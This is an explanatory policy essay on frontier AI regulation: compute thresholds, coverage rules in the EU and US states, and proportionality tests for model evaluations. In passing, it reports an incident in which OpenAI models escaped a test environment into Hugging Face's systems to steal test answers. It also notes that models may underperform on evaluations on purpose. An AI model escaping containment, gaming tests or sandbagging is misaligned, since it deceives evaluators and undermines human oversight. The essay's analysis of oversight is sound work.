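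A national rule removes the dilemma only among the companies it binds. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China if the US slows down alone. Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to a long pause than to a disclosure duty, because publishing a safety framework barely reduces a company's lead.

### The case for regulating uses only

The critics mainly argue that a model can't predict what its user will do. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

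Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. That text is not malicious, and the model that writes it isn't shown the page behind the link. The only way to prevent a model from writing such emails is therefore to prevent it from writing any emails at all.

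The two computer scientists apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Much of the relevant information is already on the internet, and most questions an attacker would ask during the harder, practical steps are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would also have to refuse to help bioengineers. Disinformation can also be made from true statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

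They conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers try to use a model's output. An email scanner can block a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. But a model that has to infer its user's intentions will refuse some harmless requests and still miss some harmful ones.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that restrictions on releasing a model are unfair, because they burden the developer and its law-abiding customers rather than the criminal. They argued that such restrictions are also brittle, because they rely on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

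Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a policy of resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems and made the programs a standard part of their work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once knock major shopping sites offline. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put hospitals, schools and power grids at risk, and they concede that the US government has done little to build the resilience they recommend.

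### Harm before release, and releases that nobody can undo

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some duties on developers. They want anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, and for a closed model the host is often the developer. They cite the "least cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The UK government's argument relies on much the same idea, so the two sides disagree about who can prevent each kind of harm at the lowest cost. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, rejects any blanket rule and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

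The developer is clearly the right party to regulate when harm occurs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking, and that one was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release. No customer had misused the models, and there was no deployer for a sector regulator to supervise. Lorica would rather govern AI through existing laws on its applications but still supports concrete security requirements for training environments.

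The same incident provides some support for downstream defence, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. But most organisations that a model might attack are not technology companies, and a rule that relied only on victims to defend themselves would give the least protection to those with the weakest defences.

Monitoring works only while someone hosts the model and can see the requests. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, nobody can recall them. If a criminal runs a downloaded copy on private computers, no host can report the misuse or close the account.

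This is a good reason to test before release, but a weaker one to forbid release. The UK government judged that openness had been beneficial overall, and the Tony Blair Institute wanted a high standard of evidence before any restriction. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that backed a July 2026 letter presenting open weights as the path to safety. If a country blocks one open release, a foreign model with similar abilities may also appear online a few months later. Those months still have some value, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

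### Where the argument fits

The argument for placing duties on developers is strongest for loss of control during development and theft of model weights, because only the developer controls the training environment and the files. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay does little to weaken the argument for these two risks, since it is mainly about misuse and they say their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and to models that cheat to earn rewards.

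The case for regulating developers also applies fairly well to large-scale cyberattacks. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought open models that find software flaws added little risk, but they wanted early warning if AI became able to automate a complex attack. The network tests described earlier suggest that this has largely happened. Developers can delay a release, restrict access and watch for attacks, but they can't repair everyone else's software. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) urges every business that uses enterprise software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months. A small hospital is unlikely to manage that, so even a short delay by the developer becomes more valuable.

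Biological weapons are a mixed case. A developer can train a model to refuse the most dangerous requests, but it can't easily separate an attacker's routine laboratory questions from a student's. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and this works even if the attacker used an old model or no model.

The argument is weak for phishing and most disinformation, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. It is also a weak case for using special rules on frontier models to address discrimination. A developer can correct biased training data, but whether a shortlist is fair depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the scores. Count Your Pennies can check those better than a developer abroad can, if someone gives it the information it needs.

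## How the law decides which models and companies are covered

To comply with a law on frontier developers, a company needs to know whether the law covers it before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so legislators pick something measurable that tends to rise with danger, such as training compute, and set a coverage threshold.

In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold as a simple decision rule: whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. US banking law, for example, applies stricter supervision to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer, but the threshold lets supervisors concentrate on a few institutions and spares small banks the cost of complying.

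A measure that determines which models are covered has to be available early enough to be useful. Developers know a model's training compute before they start training, whereas test results come later and user numbers later still. Outsiders should also be able to check the figure, because a company that alone decides whether a law applies to it may decide that it is exempt. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of this risk.

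### Calculating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

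Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk, but 38% of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the state threshold.

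Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes both numbers, and many developers don't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, also estimates compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. When a developer discloses none of this, the group infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. That is awkward for regulators, because they use compute as a proxy for the ability that those scores are meant to measure.

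### The EU's two lines

The EU's lower compute threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and the model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 380 times that amount of compute.

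The higher threshold identifies models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model falls in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and can argue at the same time that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turned out less capable than expected might succeed. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

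The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, energy use, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. So the EU can remove models that the threshold wrongly covers and add models that it wrongly leaves out, if the Commission has enough staff to find them.

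According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines generally presume that a company modifying someone else's model has made a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than an ordinary business would use to adapt a model. If the company can't determine or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10^23 or of 10^25 FLOP. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

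The one-third rule is sensible for a company that teaches a model its product catalogue. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the rule would not make that person a provider.

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament, as better algorithms and hardware make this necessary. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gives less priority to the wider criteria for systemic risk.

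### SB 1047 and its veto

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models above it. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since even smaller ones might help design a pathogen. State legislators had adopted the higher threshold by the time President Trump revoked the order.

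In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost condition kept smaller developers from being covered as computing prices fell. If the price of 10^26 FLOP fell to $20 million, a university or start-up could train such a model without being covered. The weakness of this condition is that cheaper computing doesn't make a model any safer. A 2024 analysis by the California State Assembly describes one remedy, an amendment that would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

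Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

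The complaint about settings is the familiar argument for regulating uses, and it is weak when applied to risks that arise before anyone uses the model. The point about small models is stronger, but it doesn't obviously support a veto. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law could cover some small models too. A veto leaves both large and small models uncovered, which does nothing to correct the public's false sense of security.

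Newsom asked for the report by Bommasani and colleagues in the same month. The final version, published in June 2025, advised against using training compute alone and against using general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. In July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, with thresholds for compute and revenue.

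The governor vetoed a bill for focusing on large models, then signed SB 53, which also covers only large models. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, while the vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A badly placed threshold therefore does less harm under SB 53.

### California, New York, Illinois and South Korea

SB 53 has two tiers. A company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the compute figure includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. California's technology department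 may advise the legislature on changing the law's scope, according to the California State Assembly, but can't change it on its own.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. It also covered distilled models (those trained on the output of a larger model) if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced these tests with California's two thresholds. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't mention distillation, and it exempts universities in the state when they do academic research. Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

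Matching definitions make compliance easier, since a company that knows its status in one state knows it in all three, but the same gaps also appear in all three. New York's definition requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. If a company downloaded an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and added 5 × 10^25 of its own, the EU would presume that the result is a new model, because the addition is more than a third of the original model's compute. New York apparently wouldn't count the company as a frontier developer.

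South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute figure. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the Korean government believed no existing model anywhere met the criteria.

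| Rule | Which models | Which companies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | Over 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output | Any provider | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed over 10^25 FLOP; others by designation | Any provider | In force |
| Biden order | Over 10^26 FLOP; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | Any developer | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Any developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
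| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties over $500 million revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same | Signed in July 2026 |
| South Korea | Over 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, broad impact on rights | Any operator | In force, with a grace period |

President Trump's June 2026 order on early government access sets no compute threshold. It leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An official can respond to a surprising model faster than a legislature can amend a threshold, but a developer planning a training run can't calculate in advance whether the official will choose its model.

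### How compute misleads

A compute threshold can miss a highly capable model by a wide margin. Bommasani and colleagues listed DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, among the frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion parameters active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, a third of the EU's higher threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1 used more compute, but probably nowhere near enough to make up the difference.

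Better algorithms are one reason a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to get the same abilities. Matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The law would no longer cover new models with the abilities that led legislators to choose the threshold.

Distillation is a quicker route. A developer could have a large model write two trillion tokens of worked answers, then train a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the small model would take about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the American threshold. It won't match the large model in everything, but it may come close in the subject the developer chose. The computing would probably cost well under $1 million, so even New York's abandoned clause on distilled models, which had a $5 million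 minimum, would not have covered it.

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses while answering. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If a model of that size first reasons for 99,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as much. The extra reasoning may let it solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern as Bengio and colleagues, that a count of pre-training compute misses both computation at run time and reinforcement learning. The state laws count reinforcement learning but not run-time computation.

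SB 53 doesn't cover narrow models, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general output. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help design a dangerous virus, but lowering the compute threshold wouldn't bring it under the law. The legislature would need to set a separate threshold for biological models, as the Biden order did.

### How many models each line catches

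Over time, compute thresholds also cover too many models. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will reach that level by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months.

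Far fewer models exceed 10^26; in July 2026, Crowell & Moring put the number at a handful. That threshold fits the aim of covering a few developers better than the EU's does, but the fit won't last if training runs keep growing. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

These are counts of models, so they overstate the number of companies that have to comply. A developer with five models above the threshold can use much of the same paperwork for all of them. A growing share of the models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will be ordinary ones. Their developers can try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission must examine each case individually, which works poorly if dozens of companies need the exception.

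Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because a single number can't both remove weak models trained with a lot of compute and add strong ones trained with less. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, which may be reasonable since newer models have far surpassed it. But DeepSeek's R1, which is already below the threshold, would be even further from it.

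The British government's February 2024 policy paper suggested a threshold that combined training compute with tests of ability in risky fields. Officials would have adjusted it as the technology changed. The paper gave no numbers for either measure and did not say how often the threshold would change.

### Other ways to draw the line

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a measure for deciding who is covered based on what they want the law to achieve. A law to protect start-ups from paperwork might use revenue, while one to prevent cyberattacks might use tests of hacking ability, though each measure would misclassify different cases.

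| Measure | Wrongly includes | Wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models that are weak or out of date | Efficient, distilled and narrow models |
| Capability tests | Models that do well in a test but can do little in practice | Models whose testers fail to bring out an ability |
| Number of users | A popular homework helper built on an old model | Unreleased models, and downloaded copies that nobody counts |
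| Company revenue | Rich companies in other industries that are trying out AI | Well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet |
| Company spending on AI | Companies that run many ordinary AI services | Developers that copy an expensive model cheaply |
| Distance behind the best model | Many harmless models when progress is fast | Narrow models with poor general scores |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the dangerous abilities that a safety law is meant to address. But nobody can tell which models have them without testing every model, and experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust. A company that wanted to avoid being covered would also have a reason to test half-heartedly, especially if it ran the tests itself.

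The number of users is a useful measure for harms that grow with a model's reach, such as manipulation or a bias shared by thousands of employers who use the same model. It is almost useless for judging the risk from biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art. This threshold rises as models improve, so a legislature wouldn't have to guess the compute of future models. But the number of models covered also depends on the pace of progress. If the top score on a test rises from 50 to 80 in a year, the definition covers every model above 50. If the top score rises only from 78 to 80, it covers only the few models above 78, although the best models are just as capable in both cases. A model also stops being covered once it is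 more than a year behind, even if it is still dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues accept that a cruder proxy is often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as a simple first filter, followed by closer examination of the models above the threshold. A regulator could then exempt large models that prove weak, but small, strong models would never reach the second stage. To cover those, a regulator needs a power like the Commission's to designate models below the threshold. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois include no such power.

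### Covering the company instead of the model

A law can avoid some of these difficulties by covering everything that frontier companies do at the frontier. Many of the dangers come from a company's conduct more than from any single model. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that is still in training, and the OpenAI research prototype that broke into Hugging Face's systems was never meant for release. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making, because testing models one at a time can miss risks that arise from how these interact.

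Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Developers change their models often, so rules that apply to individual models need a test for which changes count. A company's duty to protect model weights or supervise internal testing can continue through every update.

Choosing which companies to cover is difficult. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as head count, and that DeepSeek built a highly influential model as a small company. A carmaker with huge revenue, on the other hand, may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 excludes such a carmaker by applying the revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small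 subsidiary.

Revenue is still a strange measure of danger. Suppose a start-up with no customers raises $5 billion and spends $2 billion training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. California law would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. A company whose revenue rises from $200 million to $3 billion in one year also avoids the heavier duties until the following January.

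A spending threshold, as in New York's first version, would cover both companies, but officials would have to check how each company divides its costs. A search company might use the same chips to train a frontier model and to rank advertisements, and it would have a reason to attribute as much of the cost as possible to advertising. Revenue is easier to audit and indicates which companies can afford compliance staff. It is a reasonable basis for sparing small companies some paperwork, though the start-up with $3 billion left in the bank can afford to do that paperwork.

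## Legal tests of proportionality

A developer covered by a frontier law can still object that a particular duty is excessive. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wants a company to spend two months testing whether its new model can attack computer networks, and the company replies that two days would be enough. EU law resolves such disputes with a three-step proportionality test. British safety law and American administrative law weigh costs and benefits differently, so the same facts can lead to a different result.

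### The EU's three steps

The proportionality test comes from Germany, and Galetta (2021) traces its structure to a 1958 Federal Constitutional Court judgment about pharmacies. Bavaria had refused to let a pharmacist open a pharmacy because the existing ones met local demand. The court struck down the restriction because the state had less drastic ways to protect public health.

EU law now requires much the same of measures by EU bodies. A measure has to be:

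- Suitable: it serves a legitimate aim and contributes to that aim consistently and systematically.
- Necessary: no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well.
- Balanced: its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

If the two-month test mostly measures how well the model writes ordinary software, it fails the first step, and there is no need to consider the burden on the company. If it does measure hacking ability but the two-day test would reveal just as much, it fails the second. A long test that reveals a little more than the short one is harder to judge. It passes the second step because no less burdensome test provides the extra information, so the AI Office has to show at the third step that this information is worth two months of the company's time.

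Whether a measure looks necessary depends heavily on how the regulator describes its aim. If the aim is to find out whether a model can break into a weakly defended network, the short test may be enough, but finding out whether it can break into a well-defended bank may require the long one. A regulator that defines its aim precisely enough can make almost any measure look necessary, so the third step often has to be the main limit on what the regulator can do.

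### How closely courts check

The EU's Court of Justice rarely applies the third step, balancing, strictly to EU legislation. When Germany challenged the EU's banana import rules in 1994, the court considered only whether they were "manifestly inappropriate". *Principle of Proportionality*, a Max-EuP 2012 encyclopaedia entry, reports that critics have long accused the court of neglecting this step and leaving EU institutions too much discretion. Germany's constitutional court made a similar complaint in 2020, when it refused to follow an EU judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

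The court is usually stricter with national governments than with EU institutions. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), it normally requires national governments to choose the least restrictive means, but strikes down an EU measure only if the measure is manifestly disproportionate. A French rule that kept foreign models off the French market would therefore probably face closer review than the same rule in the EU AI Act.

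A decision aimed at one company may also get closer review than a general rule. According to *Proportionate Sanctions*, the court reviews general sanctions policy lightly but gives decisions against named individuals a full review based on fundamental rights. A developer could try to extend that reasoning to an AI Office order, though a demand for more testing is much less serious than an asset freeze.

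The court leaves regulators some discretion on technical questions because judges are no better placed to redo a complex assessment. The leading case, from 1991, concerned an electron microscope that a Munich university had imported. The European Commission had refused to exempt it from customs duty, saying that European manufacturers made an equivalent. The court accepted that the Commission needed discretion but declared the decision invalid because the Commission had relied on experts who lacked the necessary knowledge, had not let the university put its case, and had not adequately explained its decision.

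The same would presumably apply to the AI Office. If its officials chose two months of testing over two days, a court could check whether they understood the tests, listened to the company and gave reasons, but it would be unlikely to decide for itself which period was better.

### Applying the steps to model evaluations

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, tried to work out what those reasons should look like. The paper, published in *Science* in February, grew out of workshops that the AI Office convened. Nine of the 22 authors work at the office but wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is a guide to how officials may think rather than official policy.

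They start with suitability, which they measure by informational value, meaning how much an evaluation reveals about the risk it is supposed to assess. They propose four criteria:

- Realistic: the evaluation reflects real conditions. A cyber test, for example, should include incomplete information and human behaviour. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network had no active defenders, which made it less realistic.
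- Sensitive: the evaluation can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes can't do this, and neither can one that every model fails. GPT-6.2 Astra beat that network every time, so the success rate there can't show whether the next model is better.
- Specific: the evaluation measures something that matters to the risk in question, such as an ability an attacker would need. A high score on general programming is weak evidence that a model can break into a bank.
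- Rigorous: the evaluation follows measurement science, so that it measures what it claims to and gives consistent results.

No evaluation meets all four criteria perfectly. The paper leaves regulators, advised by scientists, to decide case by case how far each must be met.

To assess necessity, the regulator compares how intrusive different evaluations are and what resources they require. An evaluation is intrusive if, for example, it requires access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupts a service that customers are using. Resources include the cost of designing the evaluation and the computing, time and staff needed to run it. An evaluation that requires fewer resources can be more intrusive. Giving outside testers full access to a model might save them weeks of work, but the developer may consider the risk of a leak a greater burden than paying for the extra work.

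Mougan and colleagues picture each evaluation as a point on a graph of effectiveness against burden. An evaluation is necessary for its level of effectiveness if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. The evaluations that pass this test form what economists call a Pareto frontier. Along the frontier, a more effective evaluation is also more burdensome, and the balancing step is to choose one of these evaluations.

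The figures in this table are invented for a hypothetical regulator that can score informational value from 0 to 100 and treats anything under 30 as unsuitable.

| Evaluation | Informational value | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quiz that every recent model passes | 10 | €10,000 | Not suitable: below the minimum of 30 |
| B: search for software flaws, with testers building each exercise by hand | 50 | €400,000 | Not necessary: C is as informative and cheaper |
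| C: the same search, automated | 50 | €100,000 | Passes all three steps |
| D: month-long attack on a copy of a bank's network | 55 | €5 million | Not balanced: 5 more points for 50 times the cost |

Real evaluations are harder to rank. Evaluation B might be more realistic than C, while C includes enough exercises to give statistically reliable results. Mougan and colleagues accept that informational value has several dimensions, so a single score is not enough. They write that where the evidence is unclear, someone has to judge whether the remaining differences matter for the risk in question. If the differences are negligible, the regulator can treat the two evaluations as equally effective and require only the cheaper one.

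The balance between C and D also depends on the model. If C showed that the model could find serious flaws on its own, the extra information from D might be worth €5 million. Mougan and colleagues want regulators to use the latest estimate of how likely and severe the harm is, and to consider how confident they are in it. For a new model with no estimate, they suggest using early signs such as the training data and the expected number of users.

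They also weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity, and they give less weight to constraints a company imposed on itself. For example, a developer that has announced a launch for next week has a weak objection to a two-week test that would delay it.

The EU code of practice contains some of the same ideas. The introductory recitals in the chapter published by the European Commission call for scrutiny and paperwork in proportion to the systemic risk, and let a developer reuse an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Smaller companies may get simplified ways to comply, including exemptions from some reporting. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Regulators who favor caution and companies that want lighter requirements can therefore both cite the code.

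### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate their method with one scenario in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing ways to test this ability.

HonestCyberEval is the cheapest test. Testers plant flaws in software, show the model the relevant code, and let it try repeatedly. Real attackers don't get these hints, so a model's success is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. But a model that fails with this much help is unlikely to do better without it.

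BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work. It includes more kinds of tasks from different stages of an attack, which makes it easier to see how far a model gets and where it fails. But testers have to set up several computer systems and make them work together, and each run costs more.

CyberGym includes a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes its results more statistically reliable. Mougan and colleagues also consider it highly realistic. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

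They find that each of the three methods can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides at lower cost. All three therefore pass the first two steps, and the regulator still has to choose between them at the third. The case study shows what a comparison involves and confirms that necessity rules out little when a more expensive test is even slightly better. The comparison is qualitative and gives no costs in euros or scores for any particular model. One of its authors, Mavroudis, also helped create HonestCyberEval.

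A regulator could require these methods in order, starting with HonestCyberEval, instead of choosing one for every model. If the model clearly failed, testing could stop. If the result was worrying or inconclusive, the regulator could require BountyBench, and then CyberGym if it still wasn't confident enough. Under the code of practice, companies similarly run lighter tests throughout development and examine the model more thoroughly if the results call for it.

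Screening models with a cheap test first can save a lot of money. Suppose the first test costs €20,000 per model, a thorough one costs €500,000, and eight out of ten models clearly fail the first. Testing all ten thoroughly would cost €5 million. Giving all ten the first test and only the remaining two the thorough one would cost €1.2 million, about a quarter as much.

Most of those savings would go to companies whose models aren't at the frontier. An older model above the EU's compute threshold, such as Llama 3.1 405B, might well need only the first test. The strongest models of December 2026 would almost certainly need further testing, so for them the first test would only add a small cost. That seems a sensible way to distribute the burden.

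The procedure is safe only if failing the first test means that the model lacks the ability. A capable model might fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it recognised the test and performed worse on purpose. Mougan and colleagues require a failure to be convincing and unambiguous before testing stops. They argue that the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing until the testers are confident, but they don't say how confident the testers must be.

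### Gross disproportion in Britain

British safety law starts from a stronger presumption in favour of precautions. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its reading of that phrase on a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and could leave out the precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk being much the smaller. HSE describes this as a bias on the side of safety.

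A British employer might have to take a precaution that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm, even though it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but its guide to cost-benefit analysis mentions some rules of thumb from nuclear safety. Under these rules, the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit is 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The figures come from HSE's evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

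The British rule also changes how a regulator would choose between evaluations C and D in the table. Under the EU's second step, the regulator looks for the cheapest of the equally effective measures. HSE expects a company to take the safest option whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate, even if a less protective one is much cheaper. A regulator applying the British rule would therefore start with D and ask the company to prove that it was excessive.

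HSE ignores whether a particular firm can afford a precaution, and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, holds every company to the same standard regardless of size. The EU code and Mougan and colleagues make more allowance for small developers. The British position is easier to defend for frontier models, because a start-up's model can do as much damage as Google's. That argument doesn't apply to paperwork, since letting a small company write a shorter report doesn't make its model more dangerous.

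Cost hardly matters once a risk is high enough. HSE divides risks into three regions. If a risk is "broadly acceptable", following established good practice is usually enough. If it is "tolerable", the company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If it is "intolerable", the company must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial accidents.

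HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the boundaries as yearly chances of death. A risk is broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. It becomes intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. HSE also proposed that the risk of an accident at a single major industrial site killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. California uses almost the same number of casualties to define a catastrophic risk, but it set no comparable limit on probability.

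These limits work fairly well for a chemical plant, because engineers know roughly how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has a failure rate for a new AI model, so a regulator that applied the limits to frontier AI would have little basis for judging whether a model was within them.

### Cost-benefit analysis and arbitrariness in the United States

US federal law has no general requirement that regulation be proportionate. Agencies instead face one check from the White House and another from the courts.

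Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires an agency to determine, with reasons, that a rule's benefits justify its costs before adopting it. The agency may include benefits that it can't express in money. A White House office reviews the analysis, but a company can't go to court to enforce the order.

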